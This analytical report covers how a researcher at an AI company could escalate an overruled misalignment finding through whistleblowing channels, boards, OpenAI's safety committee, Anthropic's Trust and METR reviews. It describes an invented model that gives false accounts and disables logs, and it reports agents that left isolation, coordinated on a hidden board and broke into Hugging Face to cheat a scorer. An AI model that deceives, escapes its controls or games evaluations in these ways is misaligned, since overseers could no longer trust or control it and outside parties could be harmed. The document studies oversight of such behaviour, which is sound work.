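AIWI reviewed OpenAI's original three-page policy from 2024 and sent the company 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy. AIWI's preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026), found that the new 13-page version significantly or partly addressed eight of the recommendations, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns and the new deadlines. However, the policy sets those deadlines only for misconduct reports.

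The score of eight out of 13 does not measure compliance with SB 53, because AIWI based its recommendations on general standards for whistleblowing systems. It compared the policy with the law separately. The policy had the core elements, including an anonymous channel and protection against retaliation, but did not explicitly commit OpenAI to four of the law's requirements:

- monthly updates to the reporter throughout an investigation;
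- quarterly reports to officers and directors;
- annual notice to employees of their rights;
- separate handling of reports that involve senior leaders.

AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI might do all of this in practice, and SB 53 applies whatever the policy contains. But an employee who relied on the policy alone would not know to expect a second monthly update. AIWI also found no way to appeal the outcome and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for someone who disagrees with it. This gap matters most to an overruled researcher, because the company that rejected the finding has also closed the complaint about that rejection.

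AIWI promised a fuller evaluation, but the most detailed later assessment is the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026. The institute scored policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points, such as whether investigators have enough technical expertise, and averaged the results across five areas. Anthropic received 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7.

The differences among the top three are too small to mean much, and one of OpenAI's scores looks wrong. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for two-way anonymous communication, but according to OpenAI's policy, the Integrity Line lets Compliance talk to people who file reports without learning who they are. Raising that score to 10 would lift OpenAI's average to about 5.6.

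The institute may also have been too generous in giving OpenAI 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, which AIWI had found missing. OpenAI told the institute that employees can report to a board member or committee. But the published policy's examples of where to report misconduct are managers, Compliance, HR, Legal and the hotline, with no mention of a board member or committee. An employee would want to know whether the board route exists before reporting an executive.

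The Future of Life Institute agreed with AIWI on appeals. It scored companies on whether they offer a formal right to appeal an investigation's outcome to an independent body or a board committee, giving Google 5 and Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI 0.

AIWI also warns that internal reporting can be risky, citing research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. However, most whistleblowers start inside the company, so they would make up most retaliation cases even if going to a regulator were equally risky. AIWI's *AI Companies* notes that three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the matter internally. AIWI's advice to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern is sensible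 whichever route is riskier.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The other large American developers publish less. The table shows what the Future of Life Institute found, with OpenAI and Anthropic for comparison.

| Company | What outsiders can read | Policy score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The policy on RSP noncompliance, but not its broader whistleblowing policy | 5.7 |
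| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | The *Raising Concerns Policy* | 5.4 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | A short statement about reporting to government agencies | 1.0 |
| Microsoft | Annual whistleblowing statistics | Not graded |

Google's score depends heavily on what the company reported about itself. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's previous index, Google DeepMind said its whistleblowing policies covered credible safety concerns, including concerns about loss of control, even when nobody had broken a specific policy. It reported no changes in 2026. If that is accurate, a Google DeepMind researcher could report an honest disagreement about misalignment. But outsiders can't read the rules for handling such a report, or the terms of the appeal for which Google received half marks. The appeal might cover a dispute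 over the cause of 12 false accounts, or only a complaint that an investigator had a conflict of interest.

Independent assessments of Google's system have also differed. AIWI cites an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google in the bottom three. The evaluators may have used different criteria, and an outsider can't easily tell which assessment to trust without seeing the full policy.

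Meta keeps its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy internal but summarises it in its code of conduct. It told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a further procedure for reporting noncompliance with its safety framework and specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. Employees would be able to report anonymously, and every report would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. SB 53 had been in force for about five months when the institute stopped collecting evidence, though Meta's existing anonymous hotline may have met the law's basic requirement. The planned procedure would bring the finding to people with technical responsibilities, but if the Chief AI Officer had approved the release, the researcher would be appealing partly to the person who had overruled the finding.

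xAI seems to offer the least room for a technical disagreement. It did not answer the 2026 survey. In the earlier one, it told the Future of Life Institute that its policy covered violations of law, and it selected none of the options for breaches of its safety framework or for other credible safety concerns. It accepted anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity, and it set no timelines. A researcher there would probably have to turn a misalignment finding into an allegation of illegality before the policy applied.

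The Future of Life Institute does not grade Microsoft, but names it among large companies that are highly transparent about their internal whistleblowing systems. Annual statistics can show how often employees use a system and how many reports the company substantiates, but they probably don't show what happened to a single dispute over a model's behaviour.

Employees may still be able to read a policy that their company keeps private, and Meta says its policy is available to all its personnel. But outsiders can't check whether the recipient of a report is independent of the people who approved the release, or whether the company would accept a good-faith disagreement, so job applicants can't compare companies on these points. In interviews with current and former insiders, AIWI found that a large share did not know or understand their companies' systems. One insider wrote that "it feels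 uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". AIWI gives no numbers for these interviews, so they do not show how common the problem is.

Even when a company publishes its policy, outsiders learn little about how well the system works. AIWI found no major AI company that publishes data on this, while a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI notes that Anthropic has committed to monitor and review compliance with its noncompliance policy, and has informally shared some information about how staff use the system. Outsiders cannot tell how many reports at OpenAI or Anthropic concerned technical disagreements, or whether any changed a decision.

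### The invented case at Anthropic

Suppose the researcher who found the 12 false accounts works at Anthropic and first asks informally whether releasing the model without explaining them would breach the RSP. The likely answer is no, because the RSP leaves that judgement to the chief executive and the RSO. Anthropic would probably close a formal report making the same complaint at triage, or investigate it and find it unsubstantiated.

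Citing a specific commitment would improve the researcher's chances. Anthropic promises in the RSP to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. The researcher could fairly argue that leadership broke this promise by never checking the 1,960 runs in which the deception-linked feature was inactive. But the RSO interprets the policy and could reasonably conclude that the work already done was significant.

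The researcher's report would have a firmer basis if the finding contradicted one of Anthropic's published Risk Reports. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic commits either to follow that description or to track and report noteworthy deviations. Suppose a Risk Report stated that Anthropic kept complete logs of its agents' work. An investigator could use other system records to confirm that the model had disabled a log in 12 runs. But Anthropic could still comply without settling why the model lied, by reporting the deviation in its next Risk Report, which might appear months after the release.

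The board would learn of the formal report in its next quarterly update even if Anthropic found no breach. The RSP doesn't specify how much detail an update must contain, so directors might see only a sentence about a closed case, with no mention of the 12 runs.

Researchers can also get a finding to the board without alleging a breach. Anthropic asks staff for feedback on the weaknesses of each draft Risk Report. After approving the report, the chief executive and the RSO must share it and the feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A researcher could use that feedback to describe the 12 runs and list the experiments nobody has done.

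### The invented case at OpenAI

Suppose instead that the researcher works at OpenAI and reports the finding through the Integrity Line on 11 March. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that could identify an anonymous reporter. But the researcher has already sent leadership a document about the same 12 runs, so anyone who read that document could guess who filed the report. The same would be true at Anthropic.

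Compliance would probably treat the report as an AI safety concern, since the researcher does not claim that anyone broke a rule. It would consult experts and establish who made the decision. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the staff who handle its whistleblowing reports can consult internal AI experts confidentially and hire outside experts without management's approval. An outside expert would be more independent, but the policy does not give the researcher a right to one.

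The review would probably stop there, because leadership had the authority to approve the release and had read the full report. Compliance could conclude that the appropriate people had made a business decision, even if its experts privately thought over-persistence was a poor explanation for the false accounts.

The researcher's best chance is to show that leadership lacked a specific piece of information that would be quick to obtain, such as how often the model gave false accounts when the feature was inactive. Someone could take a random sample of 50 from those 1,960 runs and compare the model's account with the system's records. At five minutes per run, this would take about four hours.

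Leadership would have a reason to reconsider whether the sample contained about 15 false accounts or none. Finding about 15 would mean the problem was far more common than leadership had assumed, while finding none would strengthen the case for the feature as a warning sign.

Compliance could recommend this check without deciding why the model lied. It could also send the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Senior leadership has already rejected the finding, and the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The researcher can ask Compliance to involve the board committee, but the policy does not require Compliance to agree and provides no appeal if it refuses.

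## Reaching the board, its safety committee or a trust

Unlike a hotline investigator, a board of directors can appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and it can tell management to delay a release without first establishing that anyone broke a rule. For an overruled researcher, it is the first body with authority over the people who made the decision.

Directors are legally part of the company, even when they are independent of management. A company acts through its board, and each director owes it duties of care and loyalty, which normally include keeping its secrets. A researcher who sends a director the 12 transcripts from the invented case has therefore disclosed them only to the company. This makes an accusation of leaking less likely, but the director can't simply hand the transcripts to a university laboratory for a second opinion. An independent director is usually someone who doesn't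 work for the company and has no significant business ties to it. They may still want the release to succeed, and may know nothing about neural networks.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a body that sits partly outside the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, while Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its directors. Reports to such a body may have less legal protection than reports to a manager. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to someone with authority over that employee, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A company director probably has the required authority, but a trustee who can't give employees instructions may not.

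### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence before leadership decides. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group assesses how a model could cause severe harm, whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The group could therefore ask why the model gave 12 false accounts. But leadership can decide without the group, which can do little for a researcher after that decision.

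The group also has weak legal backing. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company's document for SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework, does not mention the group's responsibility for these judgements. If leadership bypassed the group, a researcher might be able to show that OpenAI had breached its Preparedness Framework, but would find it harder to show that it had broken state law.

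### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and at first it was hardly independent. Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company's heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security (OpenAI, 2024). It could only make recommendations to the full board.

Four months later, OpenAI turned the safety committee into an independent oversight body that could delay a release until the company addressed the committee's safety concerns. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members: Zico Kolter, the chair, who directed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Kolter, at least, could read the 12 transcripts and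 judge whether leadership's explanation was plausible.

The committee's current powers come from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after securing 20 concessions. Under the resulting agreements, OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The committee, part of the nonprofit's board, has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release.

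The agreements also require the company's own directors, when deciding on safety and security, to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and to disregard stockholders' financial interests. If delaying a release for two weeks to explain the 12 runs would cost OpenAI $500 million in sales, a director could not properly count that loss to stockholders as a reason to go ahead. The director could still argue that people would benefit from having the model sooner.

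Outsiders can't tell exactly how far the committee's approval right extends, because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions it classes as safety and security decisions. Releasing a new model almost certainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether the committee must approve a decision to let staff keep using a model that has given false accounts.

### How well OpenAI has kept the agreements

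Not For Private Gain published a review of OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. Its five signatories, from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, regard the restructuring as "a major loss for the public", so they are not neutral, but their ratings are restrained. Of the 20 commitments they assessed, they rated five as compliant and eight as presumed compliant, mostly because they saw no public sign of a breach. They rated three as potentially noncompliant and none as definitely noncompliant. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

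These are the commitments that matter most to a researcher with an overruled finding:

| Commitment | Rating in September 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | Potentially noncompliant | The rule is in the charter, but the Hugging Face breach and other incidents raise doubts about practice |
| The committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has revealed nothing about the contract |
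| The committee can require the company to reduce risks or halt a release | Compliant | Kolter testified that it had formally requested two delays |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | There is no public evidence of staff dedicated to oversight |
| A second director, besides Kolter, serves only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | OpenAI had named nobody, with the deadline in late October |
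| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Only Altman works for OpenAI, but most directors have business ties to it or interests in the sector |

The overlap between the two boards weakens the committee's independence. In September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board, so any other member of the committee would have been a director of the company whose release the committee might block. OpenAI appointed two more directors in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but they joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

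The review's most serious concern is whether the committee learns of problems in time. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff made several judgements that a safety committee might have wanted to examine. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity by agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation of the breach.

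The review contains no reply from OpenAI, but it quotes Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards and testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain considers this description worrying because it leaves out the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. But Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so the remark is weak evidence of how the board sees its oversight role.

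### Putting a finding to the committee

OpenAI does not appear to have published a procedure for an individual employee to bring a finding to the committee. According to its 2024 description, company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Compliance can refer a concern to the committee but doesn't have to. OpenAI's published policy doesn't explain the board route that the company described to the Future of Life Institute.

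The committee has what OpenAI called "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. A researcher or their manager could raise the 12 runs at one of these meetings, if either attends. This would be easier than filing a complaint and would put the finding in front of people who can stop the release. Whether this works depends on who attends and how free they feel to contradict the executives who approved the release.

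A researcher could also write to Kolter, but would need to explain why the matter can't wait for Compliance, since the Raising Concerns Policy doesn't give employees a right to an answer from the committee.

### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board had seven seats shortly before the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists who held them. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was vacant.

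According to loops, the chief executive could break a tie under the company's charter at that time. The chief executive could therefore have decided the outcome if the six directors had split evenly over whether to reverse one of the chief executive's own decisions.

The Trust is a separate body with five seats of its own. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements designed to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees in office in October 2026:

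- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to a group of scientists advising the government on national security.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calls the Trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". That seems fair given the trustees' backgrounds. Stubbs would easily understand the statistics of 12 runs in 2,000, but the trustees would probably need help to judge whether a pattern of activity inside a network indicates deception.

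The Trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Accounts of its other powers differ. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), in the newsletter Popular AI, reports that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to the company's prospectus. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) helps reconcile the two accounts, since it requires the Trust's approval in one situation but leaves ordinary release decisions to management.

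Anthropic's directors also work under a different legal duty from OpenAI's. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. An Anthropic director who learned that explaining the 12 runs would cost $500 million in sales would have to give the loss some weight, but the board decides how much.

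### How feedback reaches Anthropic's board and Trust

A researcher at Anthropic can get a finding to both bodies by commenting on a draft Risk Report, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must pass on staff feedback after approving the report. The company especially asks for comments on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence.

This suits an honest disagreement because the researcher doesn't have to accuse anyone, and directors can see the criticism without an investigator first substantiating it. A comment that "nobody has checked the 1,960 runs in which the feature was inactive" is the kind the company asks for.

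But the feedback arrives after the decision. Risk Reports appear every three to six months, not with each new model. Anthropic publishes shorter analyses of some models in between, but the RSP's feedback procedure doesn't apply to them. If the company released the model in March and published its next Risk Report in June, the board might not receive the researcher's comment until customers had been using the model for three months. The RSP also doesn't specify whether directors and trustees get each comment in full or a summary, which could easily omit the details that make the 12 runs interesting.

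The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report themselves only when comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. In the invented case, leadership argues that the model was over-persistent. That argument doesn't involve competitors, so neither body would have to approve the report. Both would have to approve it if leadership argued instead that competitors' agents lie about their logs just as often.

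The rule is a sensible check, because any company could justify a dangerous release by pointing to its rivals. But it means that a confident claim of safety gets less scrutiny from above than an admission of high risk. People may also disagree about what counts as a major role, and the RSO decides how to interpret the policy.

On 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the more useful power to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. The Trust must approve the reviewers. The trustees therefore don't have to settle a technical question themselves or rely entirely on the executives' answer.

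A researcher can't make the Trust use this power, and the RSP provides no channel for employees to contact trustees. But the researcher could end the feedback with a specific suggestion, such as an external review of the misalignment section that covers the unexplained false accounts. If the feedback reached the trustees intact, they would know what to ask for. In the invented case, leadership rejected the finding on 10 March and released the model on 24 March. A review requested between those dates would probably finish after the release, and the RSP does not require the company to wait for it.

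### What the share offering changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering left the Trust's central power in place, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed in October. The Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Lichtenberg reports that this share never expires.

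The bigger change was to the founders' voting power. An entity belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders holds one Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. New investors can't dilute this majority by buying shares, but it ends if the entity has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

This arrangement can help a researcher, because investors angry about a delayed release could not simply vote out the board that ordered it. But the founders include the chief executive, so it also strengthens one of the two people whose decision the researcher is challenging.

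Stockholders may also be able to override the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a safeguard that lets a supermajority of stockholders act against the trustees, with a threshold that rises over time. A later essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that this could leave the Trust with little real authority. In October 2026, loops found no such override in Anthropic's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which the company has not published.

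Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, employees' support could matter in a struggle over control of the company, but it would not give a safety researcher a vote on whether to release a model.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

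SB 53's rule on quarterly sharing gives researchers at every large developer one path to the directors. Google may offer another, since the Future of Life Institute gave it half marks for its appeal process, but those appeals might go to an independent body rather than a board committee. Meta's planned procedure doesn't list a board committee among the recipients of reports, and the institute gave xAI no marks for appeals.

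### Whether a board has ever reversed management

There appears to be no public record of a board or trust reversing management on a particular misalignment finding. The closest example is Kolter's May 2026 testimony that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. Kolter said the committee's requests for information or more data before a final review had also caused delays "many other times", and reported no pushback from the company.

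This is good evidence that the committee can affect a release, but weaker evidence that an overruled researcher could persuade it to, because Kolter doesn't explain in the quoted testimony when or why the delays happened. The committee may have stepped in after management rejected an employee's warning, or it may have asked for a missing test before management had formed a firm view.

OpenAI's board used its most drastic power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors responsible for the dismissal left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review found a breakdown in trust, so the dismissal was not a ruling on a safety finding. It still shows that directors who remove a popular chief executive can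 see the decision reversed and lose their seats. A two-week delay is a much smaller step, and directors are more likely to be able to impose one without those consequences.

### Legal power and dependence on management

The main doubt about these bodies is whether anyone will tell them when they have reason to use their power to halt a release. The members of OpenAI's committee are part-time, the nonprofit has no known staff to help them oversee the company, and leadership briefs them. Anthropic likewise briefs its Trust on evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses. An executive who believes the over-persistence explanation could in good faith leave the 12 runs out of a briefing to either body, considering the problem solved.

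But legal power also helps a body obtain information. OpenAI's management has a reason to answer the committee's questions if it needs the committee's approval, and the delays Kolter described suggest that the company doesn't release models while those questions are open. Anthropic's Trust, unlike an internal hotline, can request an outside review and replace most of the directors if they ignore the findings.

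Dependence on management is therefore most damaging before a director or trustee knows the dispute exists. Once one of them knows that nobody has checked the 1,960 runs, they can ask for a sample of 50 in one sentence, and management would look odd refusing four hours of work. A researcher who gets a single page to the board should use it to explain that the runs haven't been checked, rather than to argue generally that the model is misaligned.

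The sample would show the directors how many of the sampled accounts were false, but not why the model gave them. If it turned up 15 more false accounts, the directors would need someone to find the cause, and most of the people with the necessary skill and access work for the executives who approved the release.

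## Getting an independent technical review

Some outside evaluators have the skill to investigate a misalignment finding and don't work for the executives who rejected it. They are better placed than a hotline or a board to judge whether the finding is right. But the company usually decides whether a review happens and what the reviewers see, and the reviewers can't stop a release themselves.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, does much of this work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from agents used inside AI companies, the same setting as the invented case. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

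### When Anthropic has to commission a review

Anthropic's RSP makes an external review of a Risk Report mandatory only if two conditions both hold:

1. **The report covers a "highly capable" model.** Anthropic must have concluded that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled its previous pace, plausibly because of automated research.
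2. **The public version is "significantly redacted".** It must leave out so much that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully judge Anthropic's conclusions. The chief executive, the RSO, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this description.

Neither condition concerns misalignment. A model that lied about its logs in 12 runs would not trigger a review unless Anthropic also concluded that the model had crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

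Anthropic revised that threshold in July 2026. Steady or slowing AI progress no longer counts as crossing it, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. That aim is sensible, but the change may delay when outside review becomes compulsory.

The Trust can request a public or private review whether or not the two conditions hold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which covers the August 2026 Risk Report, the Trust had not asked for one.

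Williams and Freund criticised the narrow conditions for mandatory review. They reported that Anthropic defended these conditions by saying no well-established organisations existed to do broader reviews. They replied that a commitment to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them. Anthropic has since invited METR to review several reports, which goes further than its policy requires.

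### How an external review works

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and must understand how such tests can mislead. For example, a model may behave well only because it recognises that someone is testing it.

Reviewers also need reasons to be candid. Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them, though a firm that earned 80 per cent of its revenue from those companies could apparently still qualify. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers or their superiors can have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company.

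Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, removing only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report.

The reviewers address four questions:

- Does the report contain enough information to assess the risks?
- How strong are its reasoning and analysis?
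- Do the reviewers disagree with any key claim, and why?
- What would reduce the risks further?

The reviewers also judge whether the public redactions are reasonable and whether any redaction matters to a disagreement. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic wants their judgements to "carry significant weight" with the public and its own employees, but doesn't promise to follow those judgements.

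This review assesses the merits, unlike the annual third-party review of Anthropic's procedures. As of mid-2026, Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy had no mention of a published procedural review.

The main weakness for an overruled researcher is that the reviewers start from the Risk Report. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions, but the reviewers can hardly ask about 12 runs that the report doesn't mention.

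### Whether reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. Some later reviews have been fairly critical.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, made the mildest criticism. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly but would have been better with more analysis in places.

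METR disagreed more sharply with Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

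METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, even with the revisions Anthropic was expected to make. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence.

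The next disagreement concerned the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold by then. Two groups with access to much of the same evidence can therefore disagree about a threshold, and under the RSP, Anthropic's own conclusion about automated research determines whether external review is mandatory.

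In both disagreements, METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. These cases are good evidence that METR will criticise the company's reasoning in public, but they don't show what either side would do if METR thought a model was too dangerous to release.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is the review most relevant to a misalignment finding, but its reviewers had the least access. They describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

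Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". An unexplained set of false accounts would be directly relevant to that claim. But reviewers who had only the report would have had to trust the company's list of known misalignment.

These reviews also came too late to influence a release. METR published its criticism of the February report in May, when customers already had Opus 4.6. Its reviews of the August report appeared on 20 October and 5 November.

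### Evaluators working inside Anthropic

Anthropic adopted a more promising arrangement in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with the evaluator SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

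According to a Ukrainian-language article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic gives six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. It also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

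Under these terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell the public if it considers a redaction unjustified.

Preparing evidence for an outsider can also expose gaps in a company's own investigation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models broke into real systems. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

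Confidentiality remains a problem even with extensive access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October terms describe. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the redacted evidence in general terms, but readers had to trust METR's account of it.

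SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The RSP's conflict rules cover relatives, partners and housemates, but don't mention friends or people who share an office.

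SE Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors. METR's published disagreements partly address the worry about social ties, but not the objection about authority.

The arrangement is still a considerable improvement for an overruled researcher, who can describe the 12 runs to an outsider without first persuading an executive to commission a review. METR may also be able to examine the original evidence.

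### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's work on the Hugging Face breach shows how much outsiders can learn when a company invites them in after an incident. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis.

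OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what their instructions were, what the sequence of events was, how the agents reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. The researcher in the invented case wants someone to answer questions similar to those about reasoning and concealment.

The agreement also excluded important subjects from METR's review: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work.

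The investigators read a record of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to an unauthorised message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's systems directly.

At first METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much broader set. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript each one came from. This check indicated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

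METR concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated through the board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and many of them recognised that it was outside their assigned task. They were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so they could cheat on a cybersecurity test. Some had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat.

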